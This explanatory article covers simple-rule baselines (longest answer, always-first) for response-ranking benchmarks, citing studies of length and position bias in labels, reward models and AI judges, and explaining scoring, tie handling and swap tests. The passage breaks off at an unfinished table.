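# Simple heuristic baselines for response-ranking benchmarks: testing whether length or order gives the answer away

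## What is a response-ranking benchmark, and what could a simple rule exploit in it?

A response-ranking benchmark is a test set for models that evaluate text. Each item has a prompt, two or more candidate answers, and a label that records which answer is better. The model under test picks an answer for each item, and its score is the share of picks that match the labels. These benchmarks test two kinds of model, both called "rankers" here. A reward model gives each answer a number that should reflect how good people would find it. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers.

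A good score is evidence of good judgement only if a much simpler method would not get the same score. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of the items. Then a one-line program that picks the answer with more characters scores 80%, and a ranker with the same score may be using a method no more sophisticated. Length is a surface cue, a feature anyone can read off an answer without understanding it, as are position, formatting and opening words. A surface cue becomes a shortcut when it predicts the labels although the benchmark's builders wanted to measure something else. A simple-rule baseline is the score of a fixed rule that uses one such cue, such as "pick the longest" or "pick the first". Some builders now compute these baselines themselves. For example, *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for ranking research ideas, includes the score that a plain word count would get.

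### How an item is built and scored

Each item in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In some items the chosen answer is working code and the rejected one contains a bug. In others the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins, and random picking would get 50%. The successor, RewardBench 2, has four answers per prompt, so random picking would get 25%. Other benchmarks allow ties, such as *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which collected human verdicts of "A", "B" or "tie" on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages.

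An AI judge usually gets both answers in a single prompt and returns a verdict, so one answer always comes before the other. A reward model that scores answers one at a time has no such order.

These scores matter because of what developers do with rankers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to fit a chatbot to people's preferences, developers first train a reward model on pairs that people have compared. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their rewards $r$:

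$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

An answer whose reward is one point higher than another's has a 73% chance of beating it. An optimiser then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn more reward. If the reward model rewards length as if it were quality, the optimiser will push the chatbot towards long answers, and nothing in the procedure will flag the problem. AI judges have similar influence, since developers use their verdicts to rank chatbots and produce training data. People choosing a reward model or a judge often start from its benchmark score.

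### How surface cues get into the labels

The easiest way to get one good and one bad answer to the same prompt is to take them from a strong model and a weak one. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long texts, a large part of the chosen answers come from proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models. The rejected answers are also more often short. Similarly, in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which has 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, strong closed models supply more of the chosen answers and mid-sized models more of the rejected ones. For its mathematics items, RewardBench pairs reference solutions written by people with faulty solutions from a language model. In such pairs, any stylistic habit that separates the two sources will predict the label, whether or not it is related to correctness.

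Annotators' judgments can also make length a clue to the preferred answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt. Of the twelve text features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, with the prompt, the model and the position on screen held constant. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points. The link with length is a correlation, and longer answers may well have had more content. But raters also tended to see longer answers as more factual, and a benchmark's labels would reflect that kind of impression.

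Evidence that people favour whatever comes first is more mixed. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange created a natural experiment when it stopped listing equally scored answers from oldest to newest and began to shuffle them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. But *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, found almost no position effect in its human judges (−1.76) and a clear length effect (+12.9%). The difference may be due to effort, since a website visitor can vote after reading one answer, whereas a judge is recruited to compare them. Users of the French government's public chatbot arena are more like website visitors, and *compar:IA* (2026), the paper that describes the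 arena, warns that some may vote without reading both answers carefully, or judge by length, tone or formatting.

The simplest way for order to give the answer away is through the data file. A prompt-chosen-rejected trio lists the better answer before the worse one. This is harmless for a reward model that scores each answer alone. But if an evaluator pastes the two answers into a judge's prompt in file order and forgets to shuffle them, a rule that always picks the first answer will be correct every time.

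In PRIMEAPE, excluding ties, annotators preferred response A to response B in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. They may have favored the answer they read first, or the better models may have appeared in slot A more often. An imbalance like this doesn't show which explanation is right, but a rule that always picks the first response would score above 50% on those criteria in either case.

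### One item, three different faults

An invented item helps distinguish three things that are easily confused. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" One answer is a single line that gives a time. The other is four paragraphs about egg size, altitude and peeling, with a time given partway through.

Suppose a weak model wrote the short answer and got the time wrong (twelve minutes), while a strong model wrote the long one and got it right (six). The long answer is correctly labeled as better. If the builder drew a thousand pairs from the same two models, the longer answer will be the better one in most of them, and "pick the longest" will do very well even though every label is right and no annotator was biased. This cue in the labels is a property of the collection, so inspecting a single item won't reveal it.

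Now suppose both answers say six minutes and the extra paragraphs are padding, but annotators choose the longer one because it looks thorough. Their bias makes length a cue to the label, so the rule gains a point as before, and we can't distinguish this case from the previous one by its score. Detecting the bias would require showing annotators the same content at two lengths, or the same two answers in both orders.

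Finally, suppose the long answer is the one that says twelve minutes. The annotators notice this and label the short answer as better, but the ranker picks the long one anyway. Here the label is correct and the bias is in the ranker, which loses the point.

A ranker that favors longer answers loses the point on this item. But on a benchmark where the longer answer usually wins, the same bias earns points on most of the other items and raises the ranker's accuracy. A simple-rule baseline measures only how well a cue such as length predicts the labels, so it can show only that a ranker might be benefiting from this bias. Checking whether a particular ranker relies on the cue requires examining that ranker's choices.

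Mikhailov and colleagues compared the choices of twelve AI judges, none newer than GPT-5, with those of human annotators on the same pairs of answers. The human annotators chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%. The human figure measures how often the labels favor longer answers, and the gap measures how much more often the judges do. For overall quality, the gap vanished when the two answers were of similar length and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Length and content vary together in these pairs, so these results can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the content that comes with it.

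They also ran a swap test, in which the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of decisions, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. The results varied widely between judges. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose the first position both times in 45.7% of decisions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 2.2%. GPT-5 slightly favored the second position.

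### Where "presentation bias" comes from

Presentation bias is the effect that how or where an option appears has on people's choices, apart from what the option contains. The term comes from web search research, where engineers wanted to use clicks as inexpensive evidence of which results were relevant. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements while they answered questions with Google. For some of the students, a proxy server swapped the top two results without their knowledge.

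With Google's own order, on 36 pages where the first result was more relevant, students clicked the first result 20 times and the second twice. On 36 pages from the swapped condition where the second result was more relevant, students still clicked the first more often, 12 times to 9. If order made no difference, the second result should have led by about as much as the first did in Google's order. The groups were tiny (five students in the swapped one), but relevance can't easily explain the asymmetry. Joachims and colleagues called it "trust bias" because the students seemed to trust the search engine's ranking.

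In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims formally defined presentation bias as bias in the decision to click that comes from a result's position rather than its relevance to the user's needs. On their own search engine for academic papers, users clicked the fifth result for about 5% of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than they clicked the fifth. To correct for this bias, the researchers swapped neighbouring results at random, so that each was sometimes on top and the advantage of position cancelled out. Shuffling answers before showing them to an AI judge uses the same idea.

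Later work extended the term beyond position to other features of a result, including its length. *Beyond position bias* (2010) found that Google users were more likely to click results with more attractive titles. *Learning to Rank with Variable Result Presentation Lengths* (Knyazev and Oosterhuis, 2025) reviews studies that include evidence that people notice and click a result more when it takes up more of the page.

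When a judge compares answers, its verdict corresponds to a searcher's click, and an answer's place in the prompt corresponds to a result's place on the page. The analogy works well for position bias, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a catalogue of judges' biases, defines as a leaning towards answers in a particular place regardless of content. The search definition is much the same, except that it refers to clicks. The analogy also works for decoration. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of answers with equivalent content, one of which had what looked like citations added. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-5.5 picked the decorated answer 85.8% of the time, while the Claude and DeepSeek judges stayed near 50%.

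The analogy with search results is weaker for length. A search engine can lengthen a result's snippet without changing the page it links to, whereas an answer's length is part of the answer. An evaluator can swap two answers without changing their wording, but making one longer requires adding text, which may be useful.

### The check before chatbots

Researchers tested benchmarks with deliberately limited methods before there were reward models for chatbots. One well-known case is the Story Cloze task, a test of common sense in which a model reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. The same crowd worker wrote both endings for a story so that differences between writers could not give the answer away. Nine baseline methods, some of them surface-level, all scored close to chance.

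In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple linear classifier on the endings alone, without the story. Its features were sentence length, short word sequences and four-character strings. It scored 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best published result. When it had to label each ending separately, it still scored 64.5%, against 50% for guessing. People apparently write differently when asked to write a wrong ending. The wrong endings had fewer pronouns, more negative words and slightly shorter sentences (8.47 words on average, against 8.75 for right endings). The length difference is real but small, so most of the signal lay in features that people would be unlikely to write a rule for.

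Two studies in 2018 did the same to natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, the largest such dataset at the time, crowd workers read a photo caption as the first sentence and wrote a second sentence for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on only the second sentence. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the same guessing rule.

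The cues were word choice and length. Workers who needed a contradiction tended to use "nobody" or "no". Workers who needed a sentence that might or might not be true added a detail, which made it longer, and half of all sentences with twelve or more words had that label. The researchers then split the test set by whether their classifier had got each item right. A leading model of the day, given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The fault is in the distribution of examples, since, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out, the artifacts make no single example incorrect.

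In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a model that was given only one sentence of each pair. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Its accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI and 86.6% on another dataset, where it beat the best published result for models that had both sentences. The largest relative gains came on the two datasets for which people had written sentences to fit a label. Gains were smaller on the five datasets where people had only labelled existing pairs, and three of those showed no gain. The researchers found the trend too inconsistent to attribute the differences firmly to how the datasets were built.

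This check is called a partial-input baseline. It is the score of a trained or prompted model given only part of the input, usually without the question. A simple-rule baseline is cruder, since it uses a single feature and no training. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) ran the partial-input check on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by giving language models the options without the question. They added a safeguard because a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options and then answer it without relying on a shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the 2018 experiment on sentences written by language models instead of crowd workers, and the second sentence alone was again enough for high accuracy.

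## How are shortest-answer and longest-answer baselines computed?

A length baseline needs only the candidate answers and the labels. The evaluator measures the length of every answer, picks the longest (or the shortest) for each prompt, and counts how often the pick matches the label.

The shortest answer can differ depending on whether length is measured in words or characters. Suppose two answers to a question about storing half an avocado are "Refrigerate immediately, unpeeled." (3 words, 34 characters) and "Put it in the fridge as it is." (8 words, 30 characters). "Pick the shortest" takes the first if the evaluator counts words and the second if the evaluator counts characters. Word counts also produce more ties, since two forty-word answers will rarely have the same number of characters. Counting words in Chinese or Japanese requires extra software because those languages don't put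 spaces between words.

There is no standard unit for measuring answer length. *IdeaReward* counts words, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters. *Long-form RewardBench* counts tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read, using OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer. Another tokenizer would split the same text into a different number of tokens, so a token count should be reported with the tokenizer's name. Running the baseline in two units takes little extra work. If the two scores differ by several points, part of the cue probably lies in word length or formatting marks, which add characters without adding words.

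### The scoring rule

Let $f(o)$ be the number that the rule gives to candidate $o$. For "longest", $f$ is the length. For "shortest", $f$ is minus the length. $T$ is the set of candidates with the highest $f$, and $a$ is the answer that the benchmark labels as best (the "gold" answer). The item then scores

$$s = \begin{cases} 1/|T| & \text{if } a \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the baseline is the average of $s$ over all items. If two answers have the same length, both are in $T$ and the item scores 1/2. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, give the same rule in pseudocode for multiple-choice questions about videos.

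The fraction $1/|T|$ is the rule's average score on a tie if it picks among the tied answers at random. Taking the first tied answer instead, as Python's `max` function does, can badly distort the score. If a file lists the chosen answer first, every tie counts as a win, and the rule would score 100% on a benchmark where both answers in every pair had the same length.

Some benchmarks give no credit for ties. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict one particular person's preferences, and it gives a point only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher. This hardly affects most reward models, which output long decimals and rarely tie. It matters a lot for evaluators that give whole-number grades, whose rates of exact ties often exceeded 40–60% in *IdeaReward*. A judge that ties on half the pairs and gets 70% of the others right scores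 60% with half credit for ties and 35% with none.

So the baseline and the ranker need the same tie rule. One easy way to ensure this is to write a "reward model" that returns the character count as its reward, check how the benchmark's scoring code handles ties, and then run the model through that code.

### Why both directions count

Suppose a benchmark has ten pairs. The shorter answer is right in 3 of them and wrong in 6, and the answers in the last pair are equally long. The shortest-answer baseline scores 3 points plus half a point for the tie, which is 35%. The longest-answer baseline scores 6.5 points, or 65%.

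A score well below chance is a warning that length gives the answer away, just like a score well above it. The 35% for "shortest" is worse than guessing because the preferred answers tend to be longer, so a ranker that favours long answers will get a higher score. On pairs, with half credit for ties, the "shortest" and "longest" scores always add up to 100%, so running one of them is enough if the reader checks how far its score is from 50% in either direction.

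Evaluators sometimes publish the longest-answer score without calling it a baseline. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs, so always picking the longer answer scores about 58% and always picking the shorter one scores about 42%.

### More than two answers

The formula also works when a ranker must pick the best of $N$ answers, but the chance level falls to $1/N$. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one chosen and three rejected answers in most items, partly because the lower chance level leaves rankers more room to improve. *RMB* (2024) also has a set of items with one winning answer and a list of losing ones.

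It's easy to read percentages from such items against the wrong chance level. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest answer in 30.8% of cases, and the paper takes this as a sign that length is not the dominant factor. That may be right, but random picking would land on the longest answer 20% of the time, so the model chose it about one and a half times as often as chance. (This figure describes the reward model's own choices. There were no separate labels, so it says nothing about a cue in a benchmark.)

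With more than two answers, the scores of the "longest" and "shortest" rules don't have to add up to 100%, because the best answer can lie in between. If the best of four answers were always the second longest, both rules would score 0%, but a rule that picked the second longest would score 100%. Low scores on both rules can therefore also be a sign that length gives the answer away.

When items have different numbers of answers, *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) defines chance as the mean of $1/k$ over the items, where $k$ is the number of answers in each. For 100 items with two answers and 100 with four, chance is (50% + 25%) / 2 = 37.5%. Averaging the number of answers first would give three answers per item and a chance level of 33.3%, which is too low.

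Some benchmarks ask for a full ordering. *IdeaReward* has groups of four research ideas with a known order from best to worst, and scores a ranker on all six pairs within each group:

$$\text{PRA} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{1 \le a < b \le 4} s_{ab}$$

Pairwise ranking accuracy (PRA) is the average of $s_{ab}$ over all pairs, where $s_{ab}$ is 1 if the ranker puts the better idea $a$ above the worse idea $b$, 0.5 if it ties them, and 0 otherwise. Chance is 50%. The length baseline ranks the ideas by length. Suppose four ideas, from best to worst, have 400, 500, 300 and 200 words. Ranking the longest first puts the second-best idea on top, so the baseline scores 0 for picking the winner but gets five of the six pairs right, for a PRA of 83%. The two measures can differ this much on a single item, so the baseline has to use whichever one the benchmark reports for its rankers.

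RewardBench 2 also has a group of items, called Ties, with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A ranker must put every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Chance accuracy is far lower here, since a random order puts seven right answers above three wrong ones only 1 time in 120. An evaluator can still compute a length baseline by entering each answer's length as its reward.

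### Scores by subset

The longest-answer baseline can score 50% on a whole benchmark even when length predicts the right answer within each category. Suppose a benchmark has 100 coding pairs and 100 chat pairs, and the right answer is the shorter one in 80 of the coding pairs and the longer one in 80 of the chat pairs. Always choosing the longer answer scores 20% on code and 80% on chat, which averages to 50%. Any ranker can tell code from chat, and one that preferred short answers for code and long answers for chat would score 80% without judging anything else.

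*IdeaReward* takes its labels from peer reviews, citation counts and expert verdicts. While building the benchmark, the researchers tried three simple rules, which favoured the idea with more words, the one that named more datasets, or the one that named more comparison methods (existing methods that the proposed experiment would be measured against). A language model counted the datasets and comparison methods.

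| Rule | Peer-review pairs | Citation pairs | Expert pairs | Best of four, by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words | 50.1% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 24.9% |
| More datasets | 51.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 35.0% |
| More comparison methods | 57.0% | 44.0% | 69.0% | 13.0% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Counting comparison methods scores above 50% on the peer-review pairs and below 50% on the citation pairs. The average, weighted by the number of pairs in each subset (1,580 and 827), is 52.5%, which looks close to chance. Reversing the rule for the citation pairs would raise the average to 56.7%. The paper describes all three rules as close to random on the peer-review and citation subsets. That is fair for length, but a rule that finds the most-cited idea in 13.0% of groups, when guessing would find it in 25%, reflects some kind of signal.

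A baseline's overall score also depends on how the subsets are weighted. RewardBench 2 gives its six subsets equal weight, although the smallest has 102 prompts and the largest 495, so a baseline pooled over all prompts would not be comparable with the published scores.

### From one rule to many

In the scoring rule, $f$ can be any number that a program can compute from the text, such as length, counts like those in the table, or the answer's overlap with the question. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures overlap as the number of tokens that the question and the answer share, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Without the division, the overlap score would partly measure length, because longer answers tend to share more words with the question.

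"Odd one out" picks the answer that is least similar to the others. It is useless on pairs because the two answers are equally similar to each other, so it always ties. It makes more sense when one good answer appears with several bad ones that share an origin. In one subset of RewardBench 2, for example, the three rejected answers were responses to altered versions of the prompt, while the chosen answer was a response to the original.

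Trying more rules can detect more cues. On the expert pairs in the table, length scores 55.0% and the count of comparison methods scores 69.0%. But the best of many rules will look good even when none of them works. On 100 pairs, the score of a useless rule varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If an evaluator tries twenty independent rules of this kind, the best will score about 59% on average. Piercy and colleagues call the best of their five rules an oracle upper bound, because someone without the labels wouldn't know which rule to choose. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for surface patterns automatically, corrects its significance tests for the number of patterns tried.

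### Fitting a small classifier

The next step is to let the labels determine $f$. The evaluator measures several features $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of each answer and fits a weight for each:

$$f(o) = w_1 x_1(o) + \dots + w_m x_m(o)$$

The evaluator fits a logistic regression to the difference between two answers' features, with $f$ in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. This is in effect a tiny reward model that uses only surface features. The evaluator has to shuffle the order of the answers in the training pairs, because if the preferred answer always comes first, a classifier with a constant term can score 100% by learning to pick the first answer.

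A classifier can combine cues that are weak on their own. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tested this on a dataset of replies written at five levels of warmth. Using word count alone, a classifier identified the right level 23.6% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing if the levels are equally common. With seven surface features, including punctuation and pronoun counts, it reached 43.1%. Although word count alone was a weak predictor, the warmest reply was longer than the least warm in 79.5% of the sets of related replies. This is partly because the extremes are easier to separate than neighbouring levels. Comparing related replies also removes differences in length between topics, which can obscure the link between length and warmth when a classifier is given one reply at a time.

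Ma and colleagues trained two classifiers on their benchmark of personal preferences. One used the frequencies of 150 function words (such as "the" and "of"), and the other used five measures of style, including length. The classifiers scored between 61.4% and 65.0%, depending on the topic, and the researchers concluded that style alone could not reliably separate chosen from rejected answers. That conclusion seems too favorable to the benchmark, since the function-word classifier's 65.0% on arts and entertainment questions was higher than the scores of four of the six standard reward models tested. The comparison is rough, however, because the classifier had learned from the benchmark's own labels and its test covered only about 150 of the arts questions.

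Overfitting is a serious risk here because a linear classifier with 150 features can usually fit 150 pairs perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its score on pairs it has not trained on is informative. Ma and colleagues held back a fifth of the users for testing. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used cross-validation, which makes fuller use of a small benchmark. They split the test set into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it.

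Random splits can still leak information. One benchmark that Brown and colleagues examined has several questions about each filmed scene. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 43.0% on it without access to the videos, compared with 34.0% for a baseline that always gives common answers. When the researchers kept all questions about a scene on the same side of the split, the score fell to 38.8%, so nearly half of the lead had come from shared scenes. The equivalent precaution for response ranking is to keep all answers to a prompt on the same side.

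Features can leak labels too. Suppose an evaluator uses the whole benchmark to calculate how often each opening word belongs to a chosen answer. If a word opens only one answer, its frequency is that answer's label. To check for this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the held-out labels and recomputing the features. If any value changes, the classifier's inputs contain information about the held-out labels.

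## What does an always-first baseline detect?

The always-first baseline is the share of items in which the chosen answer comes first. An evaluator can compute it from the labels and the order of the answers, without reading any text. When each item has two answers, a score far from 50% in either direction is a warning that order may give the answer away, as with the length baseline.

"First" can refer to different orders. Annotators saw the answers in one order, the data file may store them in another, and an evaluator may put them into a judge's prompt in yet another. The baseline's score can change with the order, so it means little unless the evaluator states which one was used.

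### Why the first answer might usually win

Sometimes the cause is only the storage format, as in files that list the chosen answer before the rejected one.

Annotators may also have favoured the response they saw first. This would fit PRIMEAPE's labels, which favour response A on most criteria when ties are excluded. But Mikhailov and colleagues had one person label each pair and a second person review the result, so no pair has independent labels from people who saw the responses in opposite orders. Such labels would have helped to show whether annotators preferred the first response because of its position or because it was more often the better answer.

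Ties lower the accuracy of a rule that always answers "A". For overall quality, annotators called 13.8% of pairs a tie, and the rule would match the label in roughly 50% to 55% of all pairs. For truthfulness, they called 72.4% a tie, and the rule would match in only 16% to 18%, although A's lead among the pairs without ties is similar. An evaluator looking for an order effect should therefore run the rule only on pairs without ties.

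Order can also carry real information. A search engine lists results by estimated relevance, a forum may list comments by age or votes, and a document's introduction comes before its details. If a benchmark's builder keeps such an order, always picking the first response will score as well as the earlier ranking did, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

### What a shuffle does to the score

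Suppose the chosen answer comes first in a share $p$ of the pairs, and the evaluator tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it. The expected share of pairs with the chosen answer first is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ was. Only chance variation remains. On 1,000 pairs the score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a score of 58% would almost certainly mean that the shuffle had failed or never run. One easy mistake is to swap the texts and leave the label column alone. Every label still reads "first", the rule still scores 100%, and half of the labels are now wrong.

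On shuffled data, an always-first baseline only checks whether the shuffle worked. If annotators always chose the answer at the top of the screen without reading either one, the baseline would score 100% on the answers in the order they saw them. After a shuffle it would score about 50%, even though the labels would still be worthless.

An always-first baseline can show whether annotators favour the answer they see first, but only if the benchmark's builder randomised the order before showing them the answers and kept a record of it. Randomising makes the first and second answers equally good on average. If the baseline then scores 56% on the recorded order of a large sample, the six points above chance come from the annotators' preference for the first position. Many datasets don't allow this check because nobody saved the order in which the answers appeared on screen.

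The baseline also can't detect a judge's habits, since computing it doesn't involve a judge.

### When the order belongs to the material

An early case is *Conversations with Documents* (ter Hoeve, Sim and colleagues, 2020), a study of assistants that answer questions about a document. Crowd workers saw only a document's introduction and asked five questions about the whole document. For each question, three workers read the full document and marked the text that answered it. The researchers split the documents into overlapping five-sentence passages and compared three ways of guessing which passage held the answer.

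Choosing a passage at random scored 0.29 on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete answers. BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, scored 0.32, which was not significantly better than random. Always choosing the document's first passage, which ignores the question, scored 0.55. A new system could therefore have beaten BM25 by a wide margin and still done worse than the first-passage baseline.

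ter Hoeve and colleagues had included the rule to see how far the answers clustered in the introduction, and they suggested two causes. The workers who wrote the questions had seen the introduction, so they may have asked about things it covered. And the workers who marked the answers read from start to end, so they may have stopped at the first passage that would do. In the one case the labels are right and the answer really is at the top. In the other, a later passage may have been as good or better, and the labels are biased. A score of 0.55 is compatible with both. Shuffling the passages wouldn't settle it either, because a system could often still recognise an introduction by its wording.

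Timing creates a similar problem in online comments. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, a 2024 study of mental-health forums on Reddit, found that comments posted within half an hour of the original post were of lower quality than those posted in the next half hour. Yet earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. A benchmark that used votes as labels would therefore partly reward posting early.

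Researchers at Stanford dealt with this when they built Stanford Human Preferences (2023), a dataset of about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments in which the comment with the higher score counts as preferred. They reasoned that an earlier comment may owe its higher score to its head start, whereas a later comment that overtook an earlier one can't. So they kept only pairs in which the preferred comment was the later one. (One line in the dataset's description has the condition the wrong way round, but the introduction and the field for the time difference agree on this reading.)

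This removes the advantage of early comments, but it means that always picking the newer comment would score 100%, apart from any pairs posted in the same second. The dataset includes both timestamps, so an evaluator has to keep them out of the ranker's input. The builders randomised which comment is called A, so always picking A scores about 50%. A ranker could still use the posting order if a comment's text reveals its age, for example by mentioning what other people have already said.

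In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, rayhou (2023), a user of the dataset, asked about another advantage. Reddit shows high-scoring comments near the top, where they collect still more votes. The builders agreed, and added that people tend to copy the votes they see. They argued that a later comment must have overcome these effects at some point, even if it benefited from them afterwards. This is reasonable, but a few lucky early votes could also lift a mediocre late comment.

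The labels split about evenly between A and B because the slots were randomised, and they would do so even if visibility had decided every vote. The even split therefore doesn't support their claim that the problem matters little in practice, although they give it as one reason. Their advice to train on pairs in which the winner has more than twice the loser's score is a better safeguard, since noise in the voting is less likely to have reversed those pairs.

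*IdeaReward* adjusts citation counts for age. Its labels compare papers released within the same three months, using each paper's citations per day multiplied by the age in days of the oldest paper in the group. Suppose the oldest paper has 50 citations after 150 days and another has 45 after 60 days. The newer paper's count becomes 45 / 60 × 150 = 112.5, so it wins although it has fewer citations. Unlike the Reddit filter, this method lets either the older or the newer item win. It assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate, which is doubtful for a paper only weeks old, since other researchers need time to write the papers that cite it. Running "pick the older paper" on the finished pairs would show whether any advantage of age remains.

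### Judges that pick the first answer

An AI judge may choose whatever comes first even when a benchmark's labels and shuffle are perfect. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 250 pairs of mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each pair has a correct proof and a faulty one. Lean's checker had confirmed both labels for four of the five types of fault, and in the fifth the faulty "proof" is Python code. The annotators' reading habits therefore can't explain the results.

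DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write such proofs, picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. The always-first rule would score 100% and 0% in those two orders. An evaluator who tested only with the correct proof first would have ranked this model above Claude Opus 4.5, the best judge in the study, which scored 85.0% in that order and 69.7% in the other.

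RRM-7B, a small model trained to reason about two answers and then choose one, has a similar problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on PPE-IFEval, a test of whether answers follow precise instructions. It scored 75.8% with the answers in one fixed order, 29.6% with every pair flipped, and 51.0% with a random order for each pair. On IFBench, which tests the same skill, it scored 74.2%, 30.2% and 53.2% respectively.

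The order of the answers decides a large share of RRM-7B's verdicts, but the 51.0% alone doesn't show this. It suggests only that RRM-7B can't tell the answers apart, which may be true. Random order keeps a judge from gaining by favoring one position, but it also hides that preference in the score.

The wide gap between the fixed orders also implies that most of the chosen answers in the test files were originally in the same slot, because flipping every pair changes an always-first judge's accuracy only in that case. In a balanced file, such a judge would score about 50% in both orders. Equal scores therefore don't rule out position bias, and the evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts on each pair across the two orders.

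Xu and colleagues also trained their own judge, shuffling the answers during training. Its accuracy on PPE-IFEval was 71.8% in one order and 71.0% in the other, and they credit the shuffling for the similarity. That is plausible, but the models they compared it with differ in many other ways, so a version of their judge trained without shuffling would have been a better test.

### Position-consistent accuracy

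In a swap test, a judge can be right in both orders, wrong in both, or right in only one. Call the shares of pairs with these outcomes $c$, $w$ and $f$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies in the two orders, their average is

$$\frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} = c + \frac{f}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - w}{2}$$

When accuracy is averaged over both orders, a pair counts as half right if the verdict flips, meaning the judge picks a different response once the order is swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) makes the same point about single pairs, noting that the accuracies in the two orders always add up to one on such a pair. An always-first judge flips on every pair and so averages 50%, the same as a judge that never flips and is right on half of the pairs.

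Position-consistent accuracy is $c$, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the chosen answer in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing in both orders as standard practice and defines the measure as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \ \wedge\ \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of items, $\bar{x}$ is item $x$ with its answers swapped, $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict and $V^*$ is the correct one. The bracket is 1 if both of the judge's verdicts are correct and 0 otherwise.

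The table applies this to three judges from FormalRewardBench, with two imaginary judges for comparison.

| Judge | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Average | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
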